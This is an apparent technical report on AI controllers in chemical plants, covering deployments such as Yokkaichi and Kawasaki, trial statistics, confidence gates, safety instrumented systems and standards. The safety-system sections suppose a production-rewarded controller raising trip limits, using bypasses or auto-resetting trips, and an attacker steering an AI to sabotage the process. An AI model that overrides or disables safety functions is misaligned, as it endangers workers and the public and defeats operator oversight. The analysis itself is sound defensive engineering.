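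Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), from a method for training robots. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, says it needs only about 30 learning trials (*AI's use in chemical plant operations*, Hydrocarbon Processing, 2022). Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in an interview for *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025) that engineers write the process boundaries into the reward, so the policy loses reward as it moves away from the desired result. Like the margins that Mowbray and colleagues built into training, this penalty does not check actions once the policy is running.

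At Yokkaichi, the AI sets the valve openings directly. The example reactor has a conventional loop between the AI's setpoint and the cooling valve, but Yokkaichi has nothing comparable to correct a poorly chosen opening.

The engineers trained the policy on a simulator of the plant and then compared its behaviour with past operating data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they checked whether the control was stable and what the AI did at times when the plant had had problems. They repeated the exercise with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the AI's instructions. The AI got direct control only after operators had spent six months reviewing its recommendations and typing in the ones they accepted.

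The main test ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that operators never took over manually and that the plant made no off-specification product. Yokogawa itself made a slightly weaker claim at the time, that "basically, no human intervention was required".

The operators were less calm than these summaries suggest. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators phoning several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Apparently nobody stopped it, and the moves turned out well. But an off switch protects a plant less if operators feel they have to ask before using it, and they may find it hard to tell an unfamiliar good move from a bad one.

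### Adoption and the 40% figure

After a maintenance shutdown, the AI resumed control and ran for most of another year. The companies announced its formal adoption on 30 March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that control stayed stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and that steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40% lower than under manual control.

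A footnote defines the baseline for the 40% as the steam "previously used to maintain the liquid level" and the corresponding emissions. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by employees of Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC, applies the same percentage to the column's steam consumption. The two amounts may be the same, but if only half the column's steam went to holding the level, a 40% cut in that half would be a 20% cut for the column. Neither account gives the saving in tonnes.

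The companies also disagree about whether the AI itself changed. The 2023 announcement says the same control model could stay in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown, and Donepudi and colleagues say it resumed without retraining. But in the customer story with the phone calls, Yokogawa says a new, more stable version started up in April 2022, after the shutdown. This affects the claim of robustness, because if engineers improved the model during the shutdown, its later performance is not evidence that it can cope with a modified plant unaided.

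Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa user conference that by 2026 the AI had been running for more than four years "without model-related problems", according to Control Global.

### What limits the AI at Yokkaichi

The companies describe several safeguards:

- Rule-based limits constrain what the AI can do.
- The plant's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stay active.
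- Staff planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctions.
- Operators monitor the column and can stop the AI and return to conventional control.

Sakura's summary is that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". But conventional control could not manage these two valves before the AI was installed, so returning to it presumably means adjusting them by hand again. After four years of automatic running, some operators may have little experience of doing that. The companies don't say how operators stay in practice, a concern Bainbridge raised about automation in general.

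None of the companies' accounts mentions an uncertainty estimate that can block or reduce an action, so the public record does not show a confidence gate at Yokkaichi. One may still exist, because nobody has published the rule-based limits, and one of them could conceivably test for unfamiliar conditions.

*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) covers seven AI projects assessed under Japan's guidelines for AI in plant safety. The Yokogawa and JSR project required the AI's output to stay within a range matching the equipment's safe operating specifications and to be stable under various conditions, but did not require the AI to recognise an unfamiliar situation.

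At that stage a person still decided whether to use each value, so an operator could act as the check when conditions were unfamiliar. The later move to direct control removed that person from each decision, and engineers have not publicly described adding an automatic check at that point. Yokogawa did use the government guidelines to verify the model, as Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023). This review was not independent, because a Yokogawa manager behind the project and his counterpart at JSR had both served on the committee that wrote the guidelines.

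### A flag for unknown conditions at Kawasaki

The closest thing to a confidence gate in the public record concerns a different plant, the Kawasaki refinery. The parent company, ENEOS Corporation, developed its own AI for this refinery with the software company Preferred Networks. The 2021 government document requires the AI to indicate whether the plant is within the range the AI was trained on, and to output "this is an unknown field" when it is not. The developers also had to limit how often the AI wrongly reports that conditions are within that range.

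That is novelty detection, and the second requirement addresses the error that would let an unreliable action through a gate. The document gives no figure for the acceptable rate and does not specify whether the flag stops the AI or only informs the operator. It also predates continuous operation by almost two years, so it is evidence of what the developers intended, not of what the running system does.

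ENEOS and PFN's AI ran a butadiene extraction unit for two days in a trial (ENEOS, 2021) and has run it continuously since January 2023 (ENEOS, 2023). ENEOS states that the AI reads 363 sensors, monitors 13 key factors such as temperatures and product properties, and operates nine valves at once. In January 2024 the companies extended the approach to a crude-oil distillation unit, where the AI monitors 24 factors and adjusts 13 valves (Indian Chemical News, *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation*, 2024). That unit has as many as 930 sensors, according to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

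With so many inputs, a flag for unknown conditions would be useful but hard to set. If it checked each of the 930 sensors separately and treated any reading outside that sensor's 99.9% range as unfamiliar, at least one reading would be out of range 61% of the time in normal running, assuming the readings were independent. A monitor that looks at how the readings vary together, such as $T^2$ and $Q$, avoids this problem.

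### A gas plant and refineries

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several FKDPP agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses an amine solution to remove acidic gases from natural gas. Engineers trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them, and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. In the first results, the process used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

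Yokogawa cites the evaluation before use and the existing plant's safety functions as safeguards, but mentions no check on the agents' confidence. With several agents, unlike with a single column, an action that is safe on its own may be unsafe in combination with another agent's. A gate would therefore need to forecast the combined effect of all the agents' actions.

Neural-network optimisers in refineries usually have less direct authority. Imubit, which sells them, says its software learns a model of each unit from its operating history and sends targets every minute to the existing control system, within limits set by plant engineers. Operators can switch it off. Imubit says deployment usually begins with an advisory period in which operators judge the recommendations. An article in PTQ (2026) describes reinforcement-learning agents that are trained on a simulated unit and issue new setpoints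 every few minutes. These arrangements resemble the example reactor, where the loops below the AI do the actual control.

However, the limits are fixed, so unlike a chance constraint they do not tighten when the model's predictions are less certain. They work well if they are narrow enough for the periods when the model is least accurate, but then they reduce production somewhat the rest of the time.

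Narrowing such margins can be profitable. One closed-loop optimiser is claimed to have more than 90 refinery applications (PTQ, 2025). PTQ reports that at the Big West refinery, the optimiser cut the unnecessary margin on flash point, the temperature at which a fuel's vapour can ignite, by 4–5 °F (2–3 °C) by moving the target closer to the specification. An error there would usually produce off-specification fuel, which a refinery can reprocess. Narrowing the margin near a runaway temperature would need much stronger evidence.

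| Site | What the AI changes | Published limits on its actions | Published use of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, butadiene column | Two valves | Rule-based limits, interlocks, operator's off switch | None described |
| Kawasaki, butadiene and crude-oil units | Nine and 13 valves | Output restricted to a safe range, interlocks | A 2021 requirement to flag unknown conditions; effect on control not stated |
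| Fadhili, acid gas removal | Process controls, through several agents | Existing safety functions | None described |
| Refineries using Imubit's software | Targets for existing controllers | Engineers' limits, operator's off switch | None in the safeguards described |

### What a trial without failure proves

A clean trial still leaves room for a fairly high failure rate. Suppose failures occur at a constant average rate $\lambda$ and independently of one another. The chance of seeing none in a time $t$ is

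$$P(\text{no failures}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean trial would have only a 5% chance. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives

$$\lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{t} \approx \frac{3}{t}$$

With no failures in 35 days, the bound is three failures per 35 days, or about 31 a year. With no failures in four years, the bound is 0.75 a year, or one every 16 months.

| True failure rate | Chance of 35 clean days | Chance of four clean years |
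|---|---|---|
| 31 a year | 5% | Practically zero |
| 12 a year | 32% | Practically zero |
| 1 a year | 91% | 2% |
| 1 in ten years | 99% | 67% |

So the 35-day test could hardly have distinguished a controller that fails once a year from one that fails once in ten years. Four years of operation is much better evidence. But safety calculations commonly assume about one failure in ten years for an ordinary control loop, and showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails no more often than that would take 30 years without a failure.

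Even these bounds are optimistic, because plant conditions change. The 35 days fell in a single winter. A serious upset that occurs once in three years on average has a 97% chance of not occurring during a 35-day test and a 26% chance for a four-year one. A record without such an upset does not show how the AI would handle one. Years of good performance by one version of the AI are also not automatically evidence for the next, and staff at Yokkaichi were already working on another version when Yokogawa interviewed them.

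Failures may also come in clusters. If a faulty sensor causes five bad decisions in one night, those decisions are not independent, and the bound applies to bad nights rather than to individual decisions. Four years without a failure would then be compatible with 0.75 bad nights a year, or almost four bad decisions a year.

The result also depends on what counts as a failure. For the 35 days, success clearly meant no takeover and no off-specification product. "Without model-related problems" is vaguer, and a case in which a bad sensor misled a sound model might not count as a failure. The companies have not published how often the rule-based limits held the AI back or how often operators stopped it during the four years. The record is therefore evidence about the AI together with its safeguards, and it would be a mistake to use it as a reason to remove one of them.

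Pooling operating time across plants could shorten the wait. Ninety similar applications that each ran for four months without failure would add up to the 30 years. This would work only if vendors reported every failure, including those in trials that customers abandoned, and if the units were alike enough to share a failure rate.

Minor events would provide evidence sooner because they happen more often. At Yokkaichi, the AI is meant to keep the column's level within 5% of its target. Engineers could use the four years of records to calculate what an uncertainty estimate would have been before each action, then check whether it was higher before the level left that band. This would test, without risk to the column, whether the estimate gives any warning. It would not show what would have happened if the gate had refused an action.

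## How does a safety instrumented system interact with a learned controller?

The companies that let an AI move valves kept their interlocks and shutdown systems. The protection these provide depends on how often the AI triggers them and whether it can interfere with them.

### From sensor to valve

A safety instrumented function (SIF) usually consists of a sensor, a logic solver and a valve. In the example reactor, the sensor is a second thermometer, separate from the one the cooling loop uses. The logic solver is a small computer that cuts the power to a solenoid valve when the second thermometer's reading reaches 100 °C. A spring then closes the feed valve. A power failure also stops the feed, so the design is fail-safe. The drawback is that fail-safe devices also stop the plant when nothing dangerous has happened, as *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) explains.

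Some faults remain hidden. A feed valve that has rusted open looks like a healthy open valve until it has to close, so engineers test the function at intervals. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate of $\lambda$ a year and the tests are $\tau$ years apart, each fault lasts half an interval on average. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then roughly

$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\lambda\tau}{2}$$

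Suppose the example function develops such a fault once in a hundred years and staff test it every year. Its PFD is then 0.005, so it fails on one demand in 200. Suppose the valve contributes 0.0038 of this, the thermometer 0.001 and the logic solver 0.0002.

The standards sort these functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | PFD | Risk reduction factor | Dangerous failures per hour |
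|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The PFD column is for low-demand operation, which means no more than one demand a year on average. For functions that act more often, engineers use the failure rate in the last column. Lundteigen notes that people debate this boundary, which may have been a pragmatic choice, but it affects the example function's SIL. The function's PFD of 0.005 puts it in SIL 2, while its failure rate of 0.01 a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, puts it only in SIL 1. An AI that causes more than one demand a year would therefore lower the same hardware from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

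Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) combines these figures into an accident frequency:

$$f_{\text{accident}} = f_{\text{initiating}} \times \text{PFD}_1 \times \text{PFD}_2 \times \cdots$$

Here $f_{\text{initiating}}$ is how often something starts the dangerous sequence, and each PFD is the probability that one protective layer fails on demand. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event.

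### How many demands would the AI cause?

Suppose one in 10,000 of the AI's proposals would drive the tank to 100 °C if nothing stopped it. With 105,120 proposals a year, that makes 10.5 demands a year. Suppose also that the company's target is at most one burst vessel in 10,000 years.

| Gate | Demands a year | Accidents in 10,000 years, by multiplication | Accidents in 10,000 years, one per hidden fault |
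|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 526 | 90 |
| Stops 90% of bad proposals | 1.05 | 53 | 38 |
| Stops 99% | 0.105 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Simple multiplication gives too many accidents when demands are frequent, because it lets one hidden fault cause several. In reality the first accident reveals the fault. The last column corrects for this with

$$f_{\text{accident}} = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-D\tau}}{D\tau}\right)$$

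where $D$ is the number of demands a year and the bracket is the share of hidden faults that meet a demand before the next test. At low demand rates the two methods nearly agree.

A gate that stops 90% of bad proposals leaves the demand rate just above the once-a-year boundary. A gate that stops 99% brings the plant well into low-demand operation but still leaves five times as many accidents as the target allows. To meet the target with this SIF alone, the gate would have to stop 99.8% of bad proposals, reducing demands to 0.02 a year. Proving a rate that low with 95% confidence would take 150 years without a demand, by the rule for failure-free trials in the previous section.

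### Two limits on what engineers may claim

Under the first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), analysts may not assume that a basic process control system (BPCS) fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour (0.088 times a year, or about once in 11 years) unless the system itself conforms to the standard. The 2016 edition keeps this limit, as Kenexis explains in its podcast.

If the gate runs in the BPCS, this floor applies to the AI, the cooling loop and the gate combined. Even with a perfect gate, the calculated accident rate would stay at 0.088 × 0.005 a year, or 4.4 accidents in 10,000 years.

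Engineers might instead count the gate as a separate protective layer, in which case the other limit applies. The 2003 edition requires the risk reduction claimed for a layer in an ordinary BPCS to be below ten, and Kenexis quotes the 2016 edition as allowing ten at most. The calculation would then have to start from the AI without a gate, at 10.5 demands a year. Dividing by ten leaves 1.05, which is far too many. Starting from 0.088 and dividing by ten would count the gate twice, because this AI gets near 0.088 only with the gate.

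If the AI instead caused no more than 0.088 demands a year without a gate, or one for every 1.2 million proposals, an independent gate could bring the accident frequency down to 0.44 in 10,000 years. The 2016 edition of the standard allows two BPCS functions in one LOPA scenario, including the one whose failure starts it. But Ed Marszal of Kenexis, who has served on the American committee for the standard since 1994, warns against crediting a control loop as protection when its own failure is the initiating event. A confidence gate that uses the AI's thermometer and runs on the same controller would be hard to present as independent.

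Marszal concedes that the floor is pessimistic for ordinary loops. At that rate, a plant with 100 loops would have about ten dangerous loop failures a year. He defends it partly because staff can switch a loop to manual or change it without a formal review. Also, SIL 1 begins at 10⁻⁵ an hour, so anyone who claims a lower rate is in effect claiming a safety-critical controller and has to design it as one. The complaint about pessimism is weaker for a learned controller, which has no comparable record in service. The floor is also only the lowest rate a plant may claim, so if the evidence points to 1.05 demands a year, engineers have to use that figure.

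So far the calculation has ignored every layer except the SIF. There are several ways to close the gap:

- A relief valve large enough for a runaway, with an assumed PFD of 0.01, reduces 4.4 accidents in 10,000 years to 0.044.
- An alarm with its own thermometer and an operator's response can count for a factor of ten, which gives 0.44. In the loss-of-cooling example, though, the operator would have barely enough time before the trip.
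- Testing the SIF every two months instead of every year lowers its PFD to 0.0008 and gives 0.73. This means proving six times a year that the feed valve closes.

The relief valve is the most attractive option because it makes the estimated accident rate depend much less on the AI. Even with a gate that stops only 90% of bad proposals, the estimate would be about 0.5 accidents in 10,000 years. Showing that a gate stops 90% is also far easier than showing that it stops 99.8%. The plant would still trip about once a year, and each trip would cost $20,000 and require a restart.

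A layer without instruments also lowers the risk reduction that the instruments must provide. Going from 10.5 demands a year to one accident in 10,000 years requires a risk reduction factor of about 105,000. IEC's *Functional safety* (2020), a report on the changes in the second edition, lists requirements for plants that claim a total factor of more than 10,000 for instrumented safeguards. If the relief valve provides a factor of 100, the gate and the SIF together need to provide only about 1,050. Kenexis' *When all you eggs are BPCS and SIS protection layers* similarly reports that engineers prefer a combination of separate layers to a single SIF at SIL 3 or 4.

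### Keeping the AI out of the safety system

An AI with access to the SIF would break the independence that LOPA relies on, because a single misjudgement could both cause the demand and disable the response. Suppose the AI wrongly treats 105 °C as harmless. It chooses a setpoint that overheats the tank, and it raises the trip limit from 100 to 105 °C to avoid a shutdown. The trip would then come too late, because even full cooling can't stop the runaway beyond 104 °C. If this happened in 1% of demands, the effective PFD would rise from 0.005 to 0.015, tripling the accident rate.

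A bypass has the same effect as a limit that is too high. Maintenance staff need bypasses for testing, but a learned controller rewarded for uninterrupted production has an incentive to use them when the protection is most needed.

A trip doesn't repair its cause, so resetting it automatically can repeat the problem even when the tank has cooled and everything looks normal. Suppose the cooling valve is stuck, and the tank takes an hour to cool after a trip and heat up again. An AI that reset the trip every time would cause 48 demands on the safety system in a weekend, while low-demand operation allows at most one a year. The first edition of the IEC standard requires the system to stay in the safe state until someone initiates a reset, unless its specification provides otherwise. The AI may reasonably request a reset and list its evidence, but a person should check the cause and give the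 command.

Koelemij, a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues in *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (2026) that AI systems should not be able to change shutdown logic or trip settings, suppress safety functions, or bypass safeguards. One of his reasons is that an attacker who manipulates the AI's data or objective could use its authority to sabotage the process while everything appears to run normally.

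The account through which the AI acts should have no write access to the safety system, so that the logic solver rejects any attempted write, whatever the reason for it. Instructions cannot enforce this boundary. Rosenthal's agent drifted because it misread the goal in its prompt, and a reinforcement-learning policy has no prompt. The first edition of the standard requires key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and an operator interface that cannot change the safety program. If the BPCS must send data to the safety system, designers should let it write only to specific variables.

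Those variables can give the AI indirect control of a trip. IEC notes that a batch plant's safety system may use different limits for different recipes, and that operators may select the recipe. Suppose the example reactor also made a second product with a trip at 115 °C. An AI that could choose the recipe could then raise the trip limit by 15 °C without permission to edit it. The same applies to an AI that switches the plant between operating modes. If a selection in the BPCS could stop the safety system from working on demand, the standard treats the BPCS as safety-related.

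Reading from the safety system is much less risky than writing to it, and it lets a gate check the control system's measurements. If the control thermometer shows 80 °C and the safety thermometer shows 85 °C, the gate should block setpoint changes until somebody finds out which is right.

### Sensors and valves in common

Many plants save money by using the same instrument for control and protection. Suppose the example reactor had only one thermometer, which gets stuck at a low reading once in 500 years. The loop would reduce cooling and the tank would overheat, but the SIF would not act because it uses the same reading. Every such failure could burst the vessel, so this cause alone could produce 20 accidents in 10,000 years. With separate thermometers, the SIF would work 199 times out of 200 when the control thermometer got stuck, which reduces the figure to 0.1 accidents in 10,000 years.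 IEC's first edition forbids this kind of sharing unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

Two thermometers can still fail together. For example, the same polymer may coat both if they are the same type and sit in the same part of the tank. The simulated acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz avoids this problem because its protective interlocks use the true state of the simulated plant. Its results therefore don't show what would happen if a fault misled the AI and the safety system at once.

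The same question applies to valves. In the acetone plant, the pressure controller and a protective interlock both use the hydrogen vent. If the vent can open only to 20%, pressure rises and may cause a demand on the interlock, which can't open the vent any further. The interlock also opens a separate blowdown valve, which helps. Lundteigen describes a partial solution in which two shutdown systems share a valve but each has its own solenoid to close it. This protects against a failed solenoid but not against a valve stuck open.

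The example reactor should have a feed shut-off valve that the AI never moves. If the SIF relied on the valve that controls the feed rate, that valve sticking wide open could both cause the overheating and prevent the SIF from shutting off the feed. A controller that adjusts the valve every five minutes could also wear it out sooner, so the failure rate assumed in the old LOPA might no longer apply.

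### Good control can hide failing equipment

Feedback control can hide a fault from operators as well as from a monitor. Vyas and Mercangöz raised the cooling water temperature in their simulated plant by 3 °C. The column pressure rose by at most 0.011 bar, about 3% of the distance to its trip, so an operator watching only the pressure would have noticed almost nothing. Meanwhile, the cooling valve moved from about 60% to 69% open.

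An ordinary loop usually has one valve to compensate for a fault. When that valve is fully open, the temperature starts to rise and the alarm sounds. A learned controller that can also change the feed rate and the setpoint may keep the temperature steady for much longer, but this leaves it little room for further adjustment. The next small fault can then cause a demand on the safety instrumented system with less warning.

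The damage may also affect the protective function. With the fouled jacket described earlier, full cooling could no longer stop a runaway above 100 °C. A SIF that acts at 100 °C could work perfectly and still act too late, a risk that its PFD does not include. Engineers need to monitor how far the controller opens the valve to hold 80 °C, for example by setting a maintenance limit on that opening.

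Successful control can hide faults in the SIF too. A plant that trips once a year gets an occasional real test of its feed valve. If a good learned controller reduces demands to one every ten years, a seized valve will usually stay hidden until the next planned test. It would be a mistake to postpone tests because the plant is running well, since doubling the test interval doubles the PFD.

### Running closer to the trip

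An optimiser improves a process by using margins that operators left unused. Suppose the AI raises the example reactor's usual temperature from 80 to 86 °C in small steps, and the gate correctly classifies each step as safe. The margin below the trip temperature falls from 20 to 14 °C. If upsets of at least 20 °C occur once in 50 years and upsets of at least 14 °C once in five, the demand rate from ordinary upsets rises from 0.02 to 0.2 a year. With the same SIF, accidents from this cause rise from one to ten in 10,000 years, even though none of the AI's proposals would itself have caused a trip.

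After a complete loss of cooling, the tank would reach the trip point in about 16 minutes instead of 30, which also leaves less time to respond.

Koelemij describes this gradual loss of margin as a possible attack, made up of changes that each look plausible. It can also happen without an attacker, as the AI optimises the process. A plant should therefore repeat its LOPA when the AI changes normal operating conditions, and the gate should limit the AI to the range that the LOPA assumed.

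### After a trip

After the safety instrumented function stops the feed, production is zero and the temperature is falling, conditions unlike those in most of the AI's training data. A controller correcting these deviations may raise the setpoint or command more feed. The shutdown valve blocks the feed, but changes to the cooling can still do harm because unreacted material remains in the tank. Lundteigen points out that for some chemical processes, the safe state requires the process to keep running until a reaction is complete.

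The order of authority should settle such conflicts. In the acetone plant, each command passes from the control loop to the supervisor and then to the safety system, which can override both before the command reaches the valve. Vyas and Mercangöz's rule-based gate also forbids setpoint changes after a plant trip. In the example, a trip should take control away from the AI and put the cooling loop on a fixed emergency programme. Lundteigen notes that shutdown systems usually also send a command to the ordinary controller, although the safety calculation doesn't count that command.

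Recovery from a trip needs its own rules. In the acetone plant, an interlock that trips on high reactor temperature at 348 K (75 °C) cannot reset until the reactor has cooled below 345 K (72 °C). The agent may request resets of interlocks that have not stopped the plant. Six of the 11 functions stop the plant and end the simulation, so these tests do not show how an agent would restart a tripped plant. As with other start-ups, operators and conventional control should handle the restart.

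### Could a learned component work inside the safety system?

The SIF described so far trips at a fixed 100 °C. A learned model might detect a runaway earlier. If it did so at 92 °C in the loss-of-cooling example, the SIF would have 12 minutes before the tank reached 110 °C, instead of five.

*Incorporating artificial intelligence (AI) in Safety-critical systems*, a project at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, concerns plants that capture and store carbon dioxide, some in remote places. It proposes using AI to warn when a plant is drifting towards a hazardous state and to predict how an emergency could escalate. It argues that some of these features need to be part of the safety instrumented system.

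Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig (2024), researchers at NTNU and the research institute SINTEF, are more cautious in their presentation *AI and Functional safety*. They expect AI to become part of a SIF only "in rare cases" and see easier uses elsewhere, such as classifying failures. An AI inside a SIF would need extra work during the system's life, including analysis of the risks the AI introduces, data preparation, training, monitoring for drift and decisions about retraining. They say existing functional-safety standards do not cover these steps, although some methods in the standards may still be relevant.

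Myklebust and colleagues start from an architecture in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. Fixed logic restricts the AI's output, a supervisor compares that output with a safe range, and a simpler backup without AI can take over. They propose adding a component that monitors for deterioration after deployment and another that retrains the model offline. To build trust, they want the supervisor to be a person. A person could decide over several weeks whether the model needs retraining, but the switch to the backup would have to be automatic, because a person could hardly make it within the five minutes between the trip and a burst vessel.

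How the AI's output is combined with the fixed limit matters more than the model's average accuracy. If either the AI or the fixed limit can trip the plant, the AI can add trips but never prevent one. If it uses other measurements and catches 90% of the demands that the thermometer or the logic solver would miss, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) falls only from 0.0050 to 0.0039, because most of the PFD comes from the valve. If the AI wrongly detects danger in one check out of 10,000, even one check every five minutes would produce 10.5 unnecessary trips a year. If the AI could instead veto trips to avoid false ones, and wrongly vetoed 5% of real demands, the PFD would rise to 0.055 and the function would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1. A learned component should therefore never have a veto, and it should be able to add trips only if its false-alarm rate is very low.

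Functional-safety standards distinguish random faults, such as a worn-out part, from systematic faults, which are design mistakes. Ordinary software has only systematic faults, so the standards try to prevent them through a disciplined development process. *VEDLIoT* (2022) argues that this assumption fails for deep learning, because a network's behaviour depends on its training data and nobody can guarantee it absolutely. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) concludes that the development of such components cannot directly meet the standards' requirements. IEC's first edition explicitly excludes AI in a narrow case. If a company relies on a general-purpose industrial controller's past use to justify adapting it for a SIL 2 function, the assessment must show that the system "does not use artificial intelligence".

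Koelemij considers it "extremely difficult to justify" probabilistic, adaptive or opaque AI in a protective role, and wants protection to stay deterministic. Determinism solves only part of the problem, because a trained network that no longer learns can also return the same output for the same readings every time. No one can list the readings for which that output is wrong, so the network is harder to check than a comparison with 100 °C.

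The main counterproposal is to treat a model's errors like the failure rate of hardware. *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) suggests combining the measured error with a statistical bound on errors in new cases to find the probability that the safety function fails. It also conjectures that analysts could account for changes in a model's conditions much as they account for the effect of temperature on hardware failure rates.

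In the example, a model that recognised 598 independent dangerous situations without a miss would have an error rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 0.1%, as SIL 3 would require, would take about 3,000 such situations. At 0.105 demands a year, the plant would need more than 5,000 years to produce 598, so nearly all of them would have to come from simulation. The bound would then apply only to the kinds of situation that were simulated, and a real situation may be dangerous because nobody thought to simulate it.

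## What do standards and law require?

No law or published standard deals specifically with confidence gates. A company that installs one on the example reactor still has many duties, because the rules for hazardous plants apply to anything that changes how the plant runs.

Laws bind the company directly, while standards are voluntary in principle, but regulators use standards to judge whether a company has done enough. In the US, for example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies to document that their equipment follows recognised good engineering practice. For a safety instrumented system (SIS), that usually means following IEC 61511. Technical reports carry less weight than standards because they only give information.

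### Analysing the hazards

OSHA's rule on process safety management, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers plants that hold more than set amounts of dangerous chemicals. A team must analyse the process's hazards, including what happens when controls fail, and revalidate the analysis at least every five years. The company must also document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and its operating procedures must explain how to avoid or correct deviations from those limits.

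For the example reactor, the team would have to add some new causes of overheating to its analysis:

- The AI proposes 88 °C and the gate permits it.
- The AI reaches 88 °C through small steps that each pass.
- The gate refuses a feed cut that the reactor needs after a cooling fault.
- A coated thermometer misleads both the AI and the gate.

The documented limits also restrict which setpoints the gate may allow. If the company has set 84 °C as the safe upper limit for normal running, the gate must reject a setpoint of 88 °C, however small the controller's uncertainty. Raising that limit would be a separate change with its own review.

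The Environmental Protection Agency's risk management rule, 40 CFR Part 68, protects people outside the plant. For the most hazardous processes, its long-standing duties on hazard analysis and management of change closely match OSHA's. The agency added duties in 2024, most of them due in May 2027, but announced in March 2025 that it would reconsider them, so a company needs to check which additions apply.

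European law sets goals and leaves more of the method to the company. The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012/18/EU) covers sites with large quantities of dangerous substances, and the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) do the same in Britain. Under COMAH, the company must take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents and be able to show the regulator that it has done so. Sites with the largest quantities must also submit a safety report. If that report describes a reactor held at 80 °C, the company must revise it before an AI starts choosing the temperature. The company may use a confidence gate as one of its safety measures, but it must justify relying on it.

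IEC 61511 organises work on a safety system as a life cycle, from hazard and risk assessment through specification, design, installation and operation to modification and decommissioning. The current edition of its first part dates from February 2016 (IEC, 2016), with an amendment from 2017. The bundle titled "IEC 61511:2026" contains this same edition (IEC, 2026), so its title can mislead buyers.

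An AI that only proposes setpoints is outside the SIS, but it can invalidate the assumptions behind the SIS. The standard requires companies to compare the actual number of demands with the number assumed when they chose the safety integrity level (SIL). Suppose the analysis assumed one demand in ten years and the reactor trips twice in the AI's first year. If the assumption were right, the chance of two or more trips in a year would be only about one in 200. The company should then repeat the analysis, and a log of the proposals permitted before each trip would help it find the cause.

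### Classifying the AI and the gate

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, contains little about AI. A table in its part on software lists AI for fault correction as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. That entry concerns software inside safety functions, so it does not prohibit an AI that proposes setpoints to an ordinary control loop.

The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The entry for IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) lists a clarification on AI among the changes and gives 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on part 1. In the draft that the British Standards Institution opened for comment under the same title, the standard applies to AI in technology class I, but to class II only in combination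 with additional requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

These classes come from ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), the technical report that Myklebust and colleagues used as their starting point. India adopted the identical text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report classifies AI by its role and by how well engineers can verify it. The table applies the roles, called usage levels, to the example reactor.

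| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Can make automated decisions in a safety-related system | A learned model that stops the feed at 92 °C |
| A2 | Works in a safety-related system without making such decisions | A model that diagnoses a sticking shut-off valve |
| B1 and B2 | Only helps engineers develop the safety-related system | A model that suggests test cases for the trip |
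| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The AI that proposes setpoints |
| D | Is outside the safety function and cannot affect it | A model that writes shift reports and has no access to controls |

The setpoint AI clearly belongs in level C, because TR 5469's example of that level is an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. A gate that reduces demands also fits level C, but only if the plant would be acceptably safe without it. Without a relief valve, the example reactor needed a gate that stopped 99.8% of bad proposals to meet its accident target. A learned gate in that role would in effect perform a safety function, and the company should treat it as level A1. Adding the relief valve makes it much easier to justify level C for the gate.

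The company could also try to bring the setpoint AI down to level D. This requires enough separation and control of its behaviour to rule out any effect on the safety function. Fixed logic could restrict setpoints to the range assumed in the risk analysis and limit how fast they change. The company would then have to show that no sequence of permitted setpoints could raise the demand rate.

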